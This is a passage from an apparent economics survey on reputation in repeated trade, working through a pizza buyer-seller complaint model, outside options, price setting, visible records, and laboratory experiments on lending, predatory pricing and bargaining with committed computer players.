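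The two limits describe the same contest only if they assume the same ending. If giving in means silence for the buyer and good service for the seller, the limits to compare are in the second and fourth columns of the table. The seller's highest limit there is ten and the buyer's lowest is about 330, so the condition favours the buyer for every pair of priors.

Each limit is only a maximum. A k_C of four means the buyer will test the seller at most four times, but she may leave after one cold pizza or never order at all. Likewise, a seller with a k_P of three need not hold out for three complaints. The player with the lower maximum therefore won't necessarily stop first.

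The limits also come from two separate games, in each of which only one side has a hidden type. Combining the games changes what each side expects. Suppose everyone knew that a normal seller would give in after three complaints and that a normal buyer would complain for much longer. The seller would then have no reason to pay for even the first complaint, so he would serve her well from the start. But then a single unrefunded cold pizza would prove that he was greedy, and a normal buyer would keep quiet about it to avoid the fine. Knowing this, a normal seller would want to deliver a cold pizza. This reasoning rules out any fixed number of tests. The weak monopolist in the chain-store game faced the same problem with its last few entrants and had to randomise.

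Schmidt had already extended the bound for games with conflicting interests to cover doubt on both sides. An opponent may resist in order to test the player or to build a reputation of her own, and the limit on her resistance, k, is the same for both motives. Let q be the probability that she is normal, w the player's worst payoff while committed, u\* his commitment payoff and δ his discount factor. He can count on at least

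(1 − qδᵏ)w + qδᵏu\*.

In the chain-store game, suppose the monopolist gets 2 when the rival stays out and −1 in a fight. If the rival is normal with probability 0.8, a sufficiently patient monopolist is guaranteed nearly 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. But when both discount factors are 0.9, k can be about 50,000, and the formula guarantees the monopolist only −1, which is worse than giving in. The rival's guarantee is equally uninformative. The pizza buyer and seller share the same δ, so even if their trade had conflicting interests, two such bounds would not determine the outcome.

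### From limits to probabilities

A war of attrition deals with both doubts at once. The player whose reputation would take longer to reach 1 gives in at the start with positive probability. In Atakan and Ekmekci's model, a player's reputation would take time ln(1/μ)/λ to reach 1, where μ is the prior probability that the player is committed and λ is the rate at which the other side expects the player to give in.

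This resembles the formula for the limits, in which the logarithm of the prior is divided by ln π̄, where π̄ is the highest risk of failure the tester will accept. When δ is close to 1, −ln π̄ is roughly (1 − δ) times the tester's loss from a failed test, divided by the gain from a successful one. The rate λ is also proportional to the opponent's loss from holding out divided by the opponent's gain from winning. So if both limits describe the same contest and rounds are short, k_P < k_C is close to the condition that the buyer's reputation would be complete before the seller's. Jurca and Faltings's guess then identifies the weaker side in roughly the way the theorem does.

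However, it overstates the effect of being weaker. If both sides build their reputations at the same speed, the one with the lower reputation gives in at once with probability 1 minus the ratio of the lower reputation to the higher. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser use this formula for their last remaining negotiation. With reputations of 0.2 and 0.4, the probability is one half. Otherwise a fight begins, and either side may lose it.

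No theorem covers the pizza trade, but the same arithmetic suggests who would be under more pressure. Suppose the seller cheats on one order in eleven and the buyer reports every cold pizza.

| Average payoff per round | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| While both hold out | 0.799 | 0.02 |
| After giving in | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| If the other side gives in | 0.99 | 0.27 |

By holding out, the buyer loses 0.001 a round and stands to gain 0.19, while the seller loses about 0.17 a round and stands to gain only about 0.08. A tiny chance of winning is enough to keep her complaining, so she expects him to give in very slowly and learns little when he doesn't. With both priors at 0.2 and δ at 0.95, his reputation would take about 6,000 orders to become complete, and hers about 16. In a war of attrition with these payoffs, about 999 in 1,000 normal sellers would give in at the start.

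The seller would be the weaker side even if the prior probability were only 0.01 that the buyer is honest and 0.4 that the seller is greedy. With equal priors, the buyer's fine would have to be nearly four times the price of a pizza for the seller to become the stronger side. Both results assume there are no soft types, who complain for a while and then give up.

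## How outside options, prices and records shift the advantage

In the pizza calculations so far, the price is always 1, the restaurant is always open, and a seller knows only how a buyer has behaved with him. Changing any of these rules can shift the advantage even if neither side becomes more patient or more suspicious. Most models of such changes leave only one side's type in doubt, so they show which side a rule favours but not who wins when both sides are pretending.

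### When the buyer would rather leave

In Abreu and Gul's haggling model, a normal trader poses as stubborn because the other side may eventually accept a poor deal. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, let the traders walk away. If each prefers leaving to accepting the other's stubborn demand, then in the only equilibrium normal traders reveal that they are normal as soon as they can.

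Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, explain why outside options can stop normal traders from imitating stubborn ones. Suppose a seller and a buyer are dividing a gain of 1, and each may be a stubborn type who demands 0.8. Either can end the talks, which gives each of them 0.25. Two traders known to be normal would split the gain about evenly. A buyer who is convinced that the seller is stubborn won't accept 0.2, because she can get 0.25 by leaving. A normal seller therefore gets no more than 0.25 even if he imitates a stubborn one perfectly, so he would rather reveal that he is normal and take about 0.5. Since normal sellers never demand 0.8, any seller who does must be stubborn, and the buyer leaves at once.

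Both normal traders benefit from being able to leave. If neither could leave and stubborn types were equally rare on both sides, the waiting game would give each normal trader only about 0.2. The option of leaving prevents this, even though two normal traders never use it and its payoff of 0.25 is too small to affect how they split the gain.

The option to leave removes the reason to imitate a stubborn trader's demand only if accepting that demand is worse than leaving. If some stubborn sellers demand 0.7, a buyer who gives in gets 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 from leaving. As Heggedal and colleagues point out, normal traders then imitate this more moderate type, and the delays return.

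Like the trader who demands 0.8, a pizza seller who delivers every order cold drives the buyer away, because she would rather go to the restaurant. A normal seller therefore has no reason to imitate him. This argument doesn't apply to Jurca and Faltings's greedy seller, who takes only as much as he can without losing the buyer. Nor does it rule out the buyer posing as honest, since the seller gets 0.19 from an honest buyer and nothing if he loses her.

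### When a better alternative helps the seller

A good outside option doesn't always help the buyer. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, studies bargaining over a price when the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the good or how good the buyer's outside option is. Either side may be committed to a fixed price. Suppose committed types are very rare, and the possible values and committed prices are varied enough. The outcome is close to what would happen if the seller could name any price up to a ceiling and the buyer had to accept it or leave immediately. The ceiling is the lowest possible outside option or half the lowest possible value, whichever is larger. The published version (2026) has the same main result.

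The outside option matters because it affects which buyers stay to haggle. Suppose every buyer can get w elsewhere and the seller asks for a price p. The buyers who want the good most accept first, and the last buyer willing to accept gains only about w. If she counters with a lower price, the seller would get less than p. As in Abreu and Gul's model, the side that offers the other more builds its reputation faster. If p is no higher than w, the seller offers more, so the buyer accepts or leaves at once.

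If buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and w is 0.1, the seller charges the ceiling price of 0.1, sells to 80% of buyers and earns an average of 0.08 per buyer. If w rises to 0.2, he charges 0.2, sells to 60% and earns 0.12. The gain to a buyer who values the good at 0.5 falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and only buyers who value it at less than 0.3 are better off. The seller earns more because buyers with low values, for whom he would have had to cut his price, go elsewhere.

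If the seller knows both the value v and the alternative w, the price is close to v/2 or v − w, whichever is lower. A better alternative then lowers the price or leaves it unchanged, so it never hurts the buyer.

The seller does even better if only he can make offers. When buyers have no outside option, a seller who can't promise to hold his price is tempted to cut it for the buyers who remain, so buyers wait and he has to start low. Economists call this the Coase conjecture. Board and Pycia (2014) show in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture* that if buyers can leave for an outside option, he charges the monopoly price in every period. He would never cut the price so far that every remaining buyer preferred buying to leaving. The buyer with the least to gain from the trade would therefore get no more than her outside option by waiting, so she leaves at the start. The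 same reasoning then applies to the buyer with the next least to gain, and so on. Since nobody waits, the seller has no reason to cut his price.

### When the alternative is a court

Some outside options reveal information about the other party, unlike the restaurant, which reveals nothing about the pizza seller. *Gambling Reputation* (Lee and Liu, 2013) studies one that works like a court. A firm faces a series of customers with claims against it. Each customer demands a payment, and if the firm refuses, the court decides and the customer bears a cost of 0.1. The firm knows whether its case is strong or weak. In the paper's example, the court awards 0, 2 or 4, and the average award is 1.85 against a strong firm and 2.15 against a weak one. The firm's reputation is the probability customers assign to its case being strong.

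Once the probability that the firm's case is strong is above 0.66, going to court isn't worth the cost. Customers ask for only 1.85, and the firm pays whether it is strong or weak. At lower reputations, a very patient firm refuses customers' demands and goes to court. An award of 0 multiplies the odds that its case is strong by 1.25, an award of 4 divides them by 1.25, and an award of 2 leaves them unchanged.

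A weak firm that starts with a reputation of 0.5 needs four more awards of 0 than of 4 to get past the threshold. With a weak case, the probability that this ever happens is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If it succeeds, it settles cheaply from then on, and no further court case can expose it. Its average payment is therefore about 2.03, compared with 2.15 if customers knew it was weak. Customers receive less because of their doubt and may also have to pay court costs.

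A small reputation helps the weak firm very little here. If its reputation starts at 0.01, it has at most a 0.5% chance of reaching the threshold, however patient it is. Under Fudenberg and Levine's bound, a patient player with the same prior would get a good payoff, because that player controls the evidence. Here the evidence includes verdicts, which the weak firm can't choose even if it refuses to settle as a strong firm would.

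Lee and Liu compare this with the lawsuits against the drug company Merck. Merck lost the first case in 2005, with a verdict of $253 million, but kept fighting and won most of the later ones. It then settled another 27,000 cases for $4.85 billion, far less than experts had predicted.

### Who sets the price

It matters that the pizza seller sets the price. *Endogenous Prices in Markets with Reputational Concerns* (Knutsen 2024) studies a seller who meets a new buyer in each round. A high-quality product is worth 1 to the buyer and a low-quality one is worth nothing. High quality costs the seller extra, but only if she buys. She can see the quality he chose in the last N rounds, and she thinks he may be a committed type who always chooses high quality. Either the buyer or the seller names a binding price, then he chooses the quality and she decides whether to buy. Knutsen compares the equilibria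 with the largest total gain.

If the seller sets the price, a normal seller alternates between two phases. While his visible record contains a lapse, he charges 1 and provides high quality, and buyers sometimes refuse to buy. Once his record is clean, he charges the product's expected value, given the chance that he is committed, and provides low quality. Buyers gain nothing on average in either phase.

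When buyers don't set the price, they can punish a lapse only by buying less often. This is a weak punishment because, although it reduces the seller's income, it also reduces what he must spend on quality to repair his record. If buyers could set the price, they could keep buying and pay him less.

Suppose high quality costs the seller 0.4 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Buyers offer him 0.60 if he provided high quality in the last round and 0.16 if he didn't. Providing low quality saves him 0.4 now but lowers the next offer by 0.44, which is worth about 0.4 today, so he is willing to provide high quality every time. A buyer can't gain by offering less than 0.60 to a seller who provided high quality in the last round, because the seller responds to lower offers with lower quality.

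The table uses these figures and a prior probability of 0.1 that the seller is committed. The seller's payoff is for a normal seller who starts with a clean record.

| Who names the price | Rounds buyers can see | Seller's average payoff | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Seller | 9 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Seller | 99 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Buyer | Any number | 0.04 to 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.56 |

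Buyers always gain from naming the price. The seller may gain too, because buyers may offer a seller with a clean record anything from 0.44 to 0.90, and the theory doesn't determine which price they offer. If buyers see only one past round, the seller is better off letting them name the price whenever that offer is above about 0.53. If they see 99 past rounds, he would always rather name the price himself.

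Banks, Hutchinson and Meyer (2002), in *Reputation in Marketing Channels*, study repeated bargaining between the same business buyer and seller. Each is uncertain about the other's valuation of the good, not the other's stubbornness. The seller does best if the buyer is almost certain that his costs are high. He may offer a lower price when he thinks the buyer is more willing to pay, so she does best if he sees a significant chance that she would accept a high price, not if he thinks she will pay very little.

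Banks (2006), in *Repeated-transactions bargaining with two-sided uncertainty*, explains how refusing to buy can bring the price down. A buyer who thinks the seller's costs are low turns down everything except very attractive prices. The seller loses sales and charges less, so she gains at his expense. She is more likely to refuse if the relationship will be long, because paying a high price would reveal that she can afford it, and he could use this against her for longer. But refusals have more effect if the seller thinks the good is worth little to her. This is in tension with the finding on her best reputation, and neither reputation is likely to be best for her in every trade.

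### How much buyers can see

Longer records raise the payoff of Knutsen's price-setting seller, but they can also make buyers worse off. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2023) uses a version of the product-choice game in which the price is fixed and effort costs the seller less when the buyer trusts him. For example, good customer service is cheaper to provide if she has bought a high-end model that rarely breaks down. The seller may be committed to high effort. Each buyer trades once, doesn't know how long the seller has been in business, and sees only how many times he made a low effort in the last K rounds, but not when. Sites such as eBay have published counts of this kind, covering the last six months.

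Pei proves that a patient seller can secure nearly his commitment payoff even if buyers see only one past round. Earlier bounds apply only when buyers see a long history. In Pei's model, a normal seller who spoils a clean record never restores it. If restoring it were worthwhile while buyers distrust him and effort costs him more, spoiling it couldn't have been worthwhile while they trusted him and effort cost less. A buyer who sees a clean record can therefore be almost sure of high effort. In Knutsen's model, by contrast, quality costs the seller more when buyers are more likely to buy, and he does go through cycles.

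The seller's guarantee doesn't ensure that buyers do well. Suppose a buyer trusts the seller only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at least 75%. She gets 1 from trusting him if his effort is high and −0.75 if it isn't. Let K be 4, and suppose buyers expect a normal seller to cheat every fourth round. A buyer who sees one lapse in the record knows the seller isn't committed, but not when the lapse happened. She therefore puts the chance that he will cheat now at about one in four and still trusts him, so he can keep cheating every fourth round.

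If K were 3, the same reasoning would put the chance at one in three. She would no longer trust him, and he would lose more by cheating than he gained. In general, if buyers need a probability of at least x, the cut-off is 1/(1 − x), rounded up, which is 4 in this example. Pei proves that when K is below the cut-off and the seller is patient, buyers get nearly their best possible payoff in every equilibrium. At or above the cut-off, some equilibria leave them clearly worse off.

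With a record of 36 rounds, the seller can cheat in nine of them without losing the buyers' trust. The buyers' average payoff is then 0.56 instead of 1, and he earns more than he would by always making an effort. A longer record lets more buyers see each lapse, but each lapse then matters less to them. Showing buyers the entire history in order doesn't solve the problem. If a seller whom buyers trust gets 1 from high effort and 1.2 from low effort, there are equilibria in which he makes a high effort only about 71% of the time (with later rounds discounted).

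### When sellers can see the buyer's record

Records can also be about buyers. Dilmé (2025), in *Repeated trade with imperfect information about previous transactions*, studies a buyer who meets a series of sellers, each once. Only she knows whether her value for the good is high or low. Each seller sees the prices that earlier sellers asked and noisy records of her purchases, like those from internet cookies, and then names a price.

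Suppose a buyer values the good at either 1 or 0.3, and sellers give the high value a probability of 0.6. If sellers had no record of her purchases, each would charge 1 and sell 60% of the time, and she would gain nothing whatever her value. With a very accurate record, the price falls to nearly 0.3. A high-value buyer would refuse to pay more, because doing so would reveal her value and lead to high prices afterwards. Sellers therefore offer the low price to avoid losing the sale. A high-value buyer then gains about 0.7 each time, while a seller's average revenue falls from 0.6 to about 0.3.

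With records of intermediate accuracy, sellers sometimes offer 0.3 and sometimes a higher price. Buyers of either value accept 0.3, so later sellers learn nothing about a buyer's value from that purchase. These discounts reduce what a high-value buyer gains by hiding her value, so she is willing to pay the higher price when a seller asks for it. As records improve, sellers offer more discounts, and once the records are good enough, high-value buyers also sometimes refuse high prices. Dilmé proves that improving the records benefits a high-value buyer when they are poor, and often when they are already good. Numerical simulations suggest that it always benefits her.

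Letting sellers see the prices that earlier sellers asked for can help or hurt the buyer, depending on the purchase record. If the record is poor, public prices help her, because a purchase at a high price reveals more about her value and sellers have to offer more discounts. If the record is accurate, public prices may hurt her, because she has to turn down more purchases to hide her value.

### Taking a reputation to the next seller

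Dilmé's buyer wants sellers to think she can't afford much. Jurca and Faltings suggest that a buyer could similarly build a reputation for complaining honestly if new sellers could see what she had reported about others. She would then have to convince sellers as a group once, instead of each one separately. Jurca and Faltings leave open how to share this information.

The limit k_P from the pizza trade shows how much she might gain from shared records. With a prior of 0.2, a seller will test her at most three times, so five sellers who know nothing of one another could deliver fifteen cold pizzas. In the worst case she averages 0.70 with each. If every seller saw the whole history, all five together would test her at most three times. If the first seller made all three tests before she tried the others, she would average 0.70 with him and 0.99 with the other four, or about 0.93 overall.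 This assumes that the sellers face the same penalty and that, as before, they can count on her not to punish refunds.

A shared record would also give a tourist a reason to complain, because even if she never saw this seller again, the next one would know she had reported a cold pizza. Normal sellers would lose the chance to cheat her before they learned what she was like. They would still earn 0.19 an order from her and would avoid the penalties for failed tests.

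In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, however, a shared reputation can hurt a government that faces a creditor with a stronger reputation. The buyer might face a similar problem if some greedy sellers had a stronger reputation than hers, but the pizza trade differs from that model in too many ways to be sure.

The records themselves are a more immediate difficulty. Unlike an honest buyer, a normal one sometimes keeps quiet about a cold pizza, and the operator counts her silence as a success. A new seller would see her complaints but not the cold pizzas she didn't report, so a buyer who complained about half of her cold pizzas could look as honest as one who always complained but had been luckier with her sellers. He also couldn't tell an honest complaint from a malicious one. The sellers who cheated her know when she kept quiet, but they could add this to her record only by admitting that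 they had kept her money for a cold pizza.

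## What laboratory experiments have found

These models are hard to check against ordinary trade, because nobody can see how likely a seller thought a new customer was to complain. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs, tell the players how common each type is and pay them according to how well they do.

### Borrowers who repay too often

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender knows how the borrower treated the earlier ones. A normal borrower earns most by defaulting, while an honest one has different payoffs and earns most by repaying. David Schmidt (1994), who is not the Schmidt behind the theorem on conflicting interests, gives the payoffs for one version in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*. In that version, 33% of borrowers were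 honest, and lenders knew this percentage. The players exchanged their laboratory "francs" for dollars at the end.

| What happens | Lender | Normal borrower |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan and repayment | 40 | 60 |
| Loan and default | −100 | 150 |

This lending game is the chain-store game with different names. A lender gains by lending only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or about 79%. A normal borrower should always repay the first three loans, then default with rising probability, and always default on the eighth.

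After many repetitions of the eight-round game, defaults became more common almost every round, as predicted, and lending often matched the theory too. But normal borrowers started defaulting later and repaid more often than the theory predicted.

Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders didn't fully believe the announced share of honest borrowers. Lenders may have expected some borrowers with normal payoffs to repay anyway, perhaps because they had met people like that outside the laboratory. Camerer and Weigelt called this belief a "homemade prior" and calculated how large it had to be to explain when defaults began. It was close to 17% whether the announced share was 10% or 33%. They then ran sessions with no honest borrowers, and 17% again fitted best.

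The table shows how a normal borrower's predicted probability of repaying changes if lenders expect 17% of normal borrowers to behave like honest ones.

| Loan | Announced prior of 0.33 only | With the homemade prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The homemade prior delays the first defaults by one round and changes nothing after the fifth loan. Camerer and Weigelt estimated it only from the first round with a significant number of defaults, so they did not use most of their data in the estimate.

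David Schmidt later fitted several models to every decision. For the sessions without honest borrowers, the theory with no homemade prior predicts that nobody lends. In the first two-thirds of those sessions, this theory fitted so badly that the best estimate treated every move as a coin toss. Homemade priors and allowances for mistakes improved the fit a good deal, but the size of the adjustment differed between experimental designs, so one cannot assume that the 17% figure applies to other games.

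Learning explains some of the early misfit. In the same sessions, Schmidt's most flexible model treated 45% of moves as random in the first third, 27% in the middle third and 17% in the last. But learning can't explain all of it, because borrowers were still repaying too often after many repetitions.

Lenders also occasionally lent to borrowers who had already defaulted, although in equilibrium one default proves that a borrower is normal. Schmidt's explanation is that people allow for accidents, such as a cheque lost in the post. If lenders think even an honest borrower may miss a payment by mistake, a good reputation can survive one default. A pizza buyer who once forgets to complain might be forgiven in the same way.

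Homemade beliefs would matter most to a buyer whom sellers have little reason to think honest. With a prior μ_B of 0.01, the limit on a pizza seller's tests was ten. If the seller also expected 17% of normal buyers to complain every time, his prior would effectively rise to about 0.18, and the limit would fall to three.

### Making default less tempting

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested one of the theory's least intuitive predictions. Once a normal borrower starts to randomise, lenders must randomise too, and they must lend just often enough to keep the borrower indifferent. Let D be the payoff from defaulting. A borrower who repays gives up D − 60 now, but if the next lender lends, defaulting then brings in D instead of the 10 from having no loan. The two balance when lenders lend with probability

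(D − 60) / (D − 10).

The predicted probability of lending is 0.64 when D, the borrower's payoff from default, is 150, and would be 0.44 if D were 100. So when default becomes less tempting, lenders should lend less often. Borrowers should default as often as before, because their default rate depends only on the lenders' payoffs.

Neral and Ochs first roughly repeated one of Camerer and Weigelt's designs, then lowered the borrowers' payoff from default. Someone who knew no game theory would probably expect this change to make borrowers default less and lenders trust them more. The theory predicted the reverse, but both of its predictions failed, and the players' behavior changed in the opposite direction.

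A homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed can't explain this, because it affects how early borrowers begin to default but not how lenders should respond to a lower D. If we assume that the prior itself rises when default becomes less tempting, we can no longer use an estimate from one set of payoffs to predict behaviour under another.

The design also differed from the original in that the game had six rounds instead of eight, the borrower faced the same lender throughout, and the experimenters automatically repaid loans on behalf of honest borrowers. Schmidt points out that a lender who stays for six rounds might try to earn a reputation for lending until the first default. But these features stayed the same when the payoffs changed, so they can't by themselves explain the players' response to that change.

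The failure matters for contests in which both sides hold out, because the theory's prediction of how fast each side gives in relies on the same kind of indifference. That reasoning produced the estimate that about 999 in 1,000 normal pizza sellers would give in at the start. Real sellers may pay more attention to their own payoffs. They would still have a good reason to give in, because holding out costs them more per round than winning would gain them. But the experiment gives little support for such a precise figure.

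### Price wars without strong monopolists

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) ran the chain-store game in the laboratory. A monopolist met a different entrant in each of eight rounds. In some sessions every monopolist was weak, while in others some were strong, meaning that fighting was always their best choice.

Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early rounds, even when there were no strong monopolists to imitate. Selten was therefore right to doubt that people would play as backward induction requires.

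Kreps and Wilson's model explains why a weak monopolist would fight early on, but Jung and colleagues rejected several of its more detailed predictions. Even the early fights are a little awkward for the model, because if the prior is high enough, early entrants should stay away, leaving the monopolist nobody to fight. Jung and colleagues also found important departures from more general versions of the theory, and Schmidt judges that homemade priors like Camerer and Weigelt's wouldn't explain them.

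Some support for homemade beliefs comes from a 1992 experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, cited by Schmidt, on a different game. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and keep the larger share of a growing sum. Backward induction predicts that the first player ends it immediately. McKelvey and Palfrey found support for a model in which players are unsure of each other's type and occasionally make mistakes. They also found a bias in players' beliefs that resembled a homemade prior.

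### Haggling with stubborn robots

In all these games only one side has a reputation to build. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*, tested Abreu and Gul's model, in which either side may be stubborn. Two players each claimed a share of a sum. If the claims added up to more than the sum, the players entered a war of attrition, in which each repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. In some versions the experimenters added computer players that never gave in.

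People imitated the stubborn computers, claiming more than half far more often when such computers were present. But they made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts. Some players instead opened by claiming only a third, which Embrey and colleagues attribute to a wish to avoid conflict.

Heggedal and colleagues let players change their demands during the game, and let some of them walk away. In Oslo and Copenhagen, 392 students played 2,180 games between 2017 and 2019, earning an average of 24 euros in Norway and 32 in Denmark. Players took turns making offers on how to split a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In the sessions with robots, players knew they had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that always demanded 70%. If a player walked away, the game ended and each side got a third of the remaining sum.

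If everyone were known to be normal, the first player would ask for about 53% and the other would accept. A robot leaves its opponent only 30%, less than the third the opponent would get by walking away. The theory therefore predicts that people will imitate the robots only when nobody can leave. The table excludes each player's first three games to allow for learning.

| Session | Subjects | Opening demands above two-thirds |
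|---|---|---|
| Robots, no walking away | 96 | 45% |
| Robots, walking away allowed | 96 | 13% |
| No robots, no walking away | 40 | 11% |
| No robots, walking away allowed | 40 | 10% |

In the sessions with robots, the results fit the prediction well. The option to leave cut imitation by 32 percentage points, and the average delay between two human players fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3. When players could leave, nearly two-thirds of games between humans ended in immediate agreement, at an average demand of 53%.

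Between 10% and 13% of players demanded more than two-thirds even where this made no sense, and kept doing so in later games although the other side nearly always refused. Heggedal and colleagues regard these players as really stubborn, which would explain why experience didn't change their behaviour.

In the sessions without robots, there is no sign that players imitated stubborn types when nobody could leave, although they should have if some players are naturally stubborn. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people imitate a stubborn type only if everyone has the same idea of what that type demands. The robots gave players this shared idea, but real people might be stubborn about any share of half or more.

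Three further versions, all without the option to leave, tested this explanation. When players could demand only 50% or 70%, leaving one way to be greedy, the share demanding 70% rose by 15 percentage points in sessions without robots. The rise was significant in only one of two statistical tests. With robots present, the restriction made little difference.

Players might also have demanded 70% because they could hide among the robots and avoid the embarrassment of being seen as greedy. In the third version, players learned after each game whether they had faced a human, and imitation changed by less than one percentage point, which counts against this explanation. The evidence for shared beliefs is less direct because nobody asked the players what they believed.

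This may be consistent with the lending and chain-store results, where people built reputations even without induced types. In those games, it was obvious what a committed player would do: an honest borrower repays and a tough monopolist fights. The honest pizza buyer's rule is just as obvious, but the greedy seller's isn't, so a normal seller may find the greedy type harder to imitate than a normal buyer finds the honest one.

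### People who leave over an unfair offer

In Heggedal and colleagues' experiment, people walked away too often for the option to save them money, although it should have done so by preventing long disputes. When players could leave and robots were present, games between humans wasted 11% of the sum on average. Among the games that ended in agreement, the loss was 2%.

Many players left even though staying would have paid more. In sessions without robots, the average demand that made the other side leave at once was 61%. A player who left in response gave up 39% to get 33%. Homemade priors can't explain this choice, nor can any other belief about the opponent, because accepting would immediately have earned more whoever the opponent was. A dislike of unequal shares can explain it.

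Suppose a player who is offered 1 − x when the other side takes x > 1/2 values the offer at

1 − x − α(2x − 1),

where α measures how much the player minds getting less than the other side. Leaving gives both sides a third, so there is no inequality to mind. A player with α = 0 leaves only if the other side demands more than 67%. With α = 1, the player leaves if the demand is above 56%. Heggedal and colleagues cite estimates from other experiments that about 90% of people have an α of 1 or less, which fits the demands that people accepted and refused.

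A greedy seller wants to leave the buyer only just better off than at the restaurant. If real buyers react like these players, many would leave before he had taken that much, so to keep them he would have to cheat less often than one order in eleven.

### Sellers whose customers make mistakes

In *Maintaining vs. milking good reputation when customer feedback is inaccurate* (2018), Mir Djawadi, Fahr and colleagues had 206 students at Paderborn University play sellers. A computer program played the customers, so the students had no reason to treat them fairly and didn't have to guess what they believed. The students earned 12.50 euros on average.

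Each seller chose high or low quality in at least 40 rounds. High quality cost 50 to produce and low quality cost 35. The price depended on the last three ratings and ranged from 45 after three bad ones to 75 after three good ones. Earning a good rating instead of a bad one therefore raised the price by 10 in each of the next three rounds, or 30 in all.

Suppose high quality earns a good rating 95% of the time and low quality 5% of the time. Choosing high quality then brings in an extra 0.9 × 30 = 27 on average and costs 15 more, so a seller should always choose it. If the percentages are 70 and 30, high quality brings in only 12 extra, and a seller should never choose it. The choice should not depend on the seller's current ratings in either case.

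The payoffs in the table are in laboratory money, at 100 to the euro, and include a starting balance of 225.

| Good ratings after high quality | Good ratings after low quality | Best policy | High quality chosen after three good ratings | Average payoff | Expected payoff from best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | Always high | 79% | 1,110 | 1,316 |
| 95% | 30% | Always high | 67% | 1,126 | 1,313 |
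| 70% | 5% | Always high | 75% | 832 | 1,126 |
| 70% | 30% | Always low | 54% | 935 | 1,005 |

Mir Djawadi and colleagues could match 164 of the students to a clear strategy. Of these, 103 always chose high quality, including 18 for whom low quality was the better policy. Another 14 always chose low quality. The remaining 47 "milked" their reputations, mostly by providing high quality until their recent ratings were good, cheating until they got a bad rating, then starting again.

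In this experiment, the deviations must come from the sellers' own reasoning, and sellers didn't correct them with experience. The odds that a seller chose high quality fell by about 1% a round in every version, although high quality was the best policy in three of the four.

Sellers also responded to the accuracy of the ratings when they should have ignored it. High quality was the best policy in each of the first three versions, but sellers chose it significantly less often in the second and third than in the first. The students' behaviour suggests that real pizza sellers would start to lower their quality well before mistaken complaints became common enough to make high quality unprofitable.
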